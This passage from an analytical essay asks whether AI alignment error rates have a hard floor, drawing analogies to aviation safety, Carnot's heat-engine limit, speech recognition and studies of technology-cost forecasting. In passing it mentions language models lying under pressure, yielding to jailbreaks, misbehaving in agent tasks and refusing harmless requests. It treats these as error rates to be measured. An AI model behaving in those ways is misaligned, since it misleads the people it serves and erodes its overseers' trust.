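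Aviation is unusually good at turning one failure into a repair for the whole industry. Under international rules, investigators look for causes to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Regulators can then require every airline to make the same change. In the 1970s, for example, after crews repeatedly flew working aircraft into the ground, American regulators required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots of approaching terrain.

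Aviation authorities also know how many flights take place, so they can calculate a rate. There is no such total for OpenAI's 19 published incidents, so they can't be converted into a rate. Even aviation's record doesn't show that regulators can verify a rate of 10^−9 failures per hour before a new system enters service. Regulators learned from accidents, which were common at first.

### Heat engines

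A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, turns part of the heat it receives into work and releases the rest. The share it releases is comparable to an error rate. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked whether engines could go on improving without limit, and whether some other substance would work better than steam. Carnot found that there is a limit, and that it depends on the temperatures alone. In modern notation, the share of heat wasted is at least

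T_cold / T_hot

where T_hot is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and T_cold the temperature at which it releases heat, both measured from absolute zero.

With steam at 600 °C (873 kelvin) and cooling at 27 °C (300 kelvin), a power station must waste at least about 34% of the heat. A good coal-fired station wastes about 55%. Its engineers know that they can cut this by at most 21 percentage points, and that they can't achieve the full cut because an engine at the limit would have to run infinitely slowly. They also know that taking in heat at a higher temperature lowers the limit. A gas turbine takes in heat at about 1,600 °C, where the minimum waste is 16%.

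Early steam engines wasted well over 90% of their heat, so a curve fitted to their efficiencies would have given almost no information about how far that waste could be reduced.

The closest equivalent to Carnot's limit in alignment is the theorem by Kalai and colleagues about false statements. Like that limit, it shows what would have to change to lower the minimum error rate, in this case how readily the model abstains from answering. However, it covers only errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Researchers have no accepted formula of this kind for lying under pressure, jailbreaks or misbehaviour in agent tasks. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will probably always exist, but this is not a proven limit, and it gives no estimate of how hard they would be to find.

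A system that already makes fewer errors can also show that another has not reached the lowest possible error rate. In 2010, speech recognition researchers knew that 20% was not the limit, because people made far fewer mistakes. Similarly, if careful human reviewers can sort harmful requests from harmless ones with fewer errors than a model, the model's refusals can still become more accurate. No such comparison exists for resistance to attack, because nobody has subjected a person to hundreds of thousands of hours of automated persuasion.

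### How well simple trends have predicted progress

Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember dramatic recoveries and failures. Researchers in two studies instead tested forecasts on every technology for which they could find suitable data. Both studies used unit costs, such as the cost of a transistor or a litre of milk, rather than failure rates.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It fitted the laws to the data up to a past date and compared their forecasts with what followed. Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced so far, did best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. The two are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially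 too. A more flexible law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

The uncertainty grew quickly as forecasts extended further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

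Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why errors grow in this way. They assume that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks never wear off. If an analyst estimates the trend from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the analyst extends it. When the trend is estimated from five past changes, the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year. If the forecast for next year is usually off by 10%, the forecast for 20 years ahead will usually be off by a factor of about 2.4.

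Farmer and Lafond checked this on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors were larger than the simplest version of the formula predicts, because good years tended to follow good years, but they grew with time at about the expected rate. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, there was some evidence, from fewer technologies, that progress was slightly slower than predicted.

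These results favour the view that a steady trend on a logarithmic chart will usually continue for a while, but they may overstate how reliably it does. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This filter used data from later years that forecasters would not have had, and technologies whose progress stopped early were less likely to pass it. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results did not depend on which data they included, which makes the bias less worrying.

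Costs are also easier to track than alignment errors. Measuring a manufacturer's price does not change it, and buyers benefit from every reduction even if the price never reaches a particular level. The formula is still a useful warning about small samples, because five generations of a model give only four changes to average. If the logarithm of an error rate behaved like the logarithm of a cost, a forecast four generations ahead would typically be off by two and a half times as much as a forecast one generation ahead.

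### Why the top of an S-curve is hard to recognise

Many histories of technology describe progress as an S-curve. Performance rises slowly while a method is new, then quickly, and then flattens as the method approaches its limit. The usual formula is the logistic curve, here written for performance instead of errors:

P(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the limit, k sets the speed and m is the time at which performance reaches half of L. Early on, the curve is almost the same as an exponential with no limit. When performance reaches a share s of L, it is below that exponential by the same share, so at 5% of the limit the gap is 5%. In the data that Farmer and Lafond used, a technology whose cost fell by 10% a year also had random yearly changes of about 10%, which would easily hide such a gap. The early part of a record therefore gives very little information about the limit.

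Once the curve is visibly flat, observers still have to work out what has reached a limit. A new method has its own S-curve, and it often starts out worse than the mature method it will replace. Suppose an old method is stuck at an error rate of 20%, while a new one has an error rate of 30% that halves every two years. The old method is better today, but the new one overtakes it in 14 months and reaches 5% in just over five years. Someone who tracked only the best score would see a flat line until the new method overtook the old one.

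People inside a field are better placed to notice such a rival than people who follow its benchmark scores, as Pieraccini's reply to Fortner illustrates. But insiders also have reasons to be hopeful, and Pieraccini could not say what the better recipe would be or when it would arrive. The cases differ most in whether anyone had evidence about the limit besides the curve itself.

| Case | Was the floor real? | How could anyone have known? | What moved it? |
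|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 2001 to 2010 | Probably for the method, but not for the task | People made far fewer errors on the same kind of speech | Neural networks in place of Gaussian mixtures |
| Switchboard at 4.3%, 2021 | Partly an artefact of the test | By checking the reference transcripts | Corrected transcripts and scoring |
| Driverless cars at 82% fewer injury crashes | Not yet known | By working out which remaining crashes the car could have avoided | Nothing so far |
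| Commercial aviation in the 1990s | No | Investigators kept finding causes that airlines could remove | Joint safety work, new aircraft and regulation |
| Heat engines | Yes, at given temperatures | From Carnot's theory | Hotter engines |
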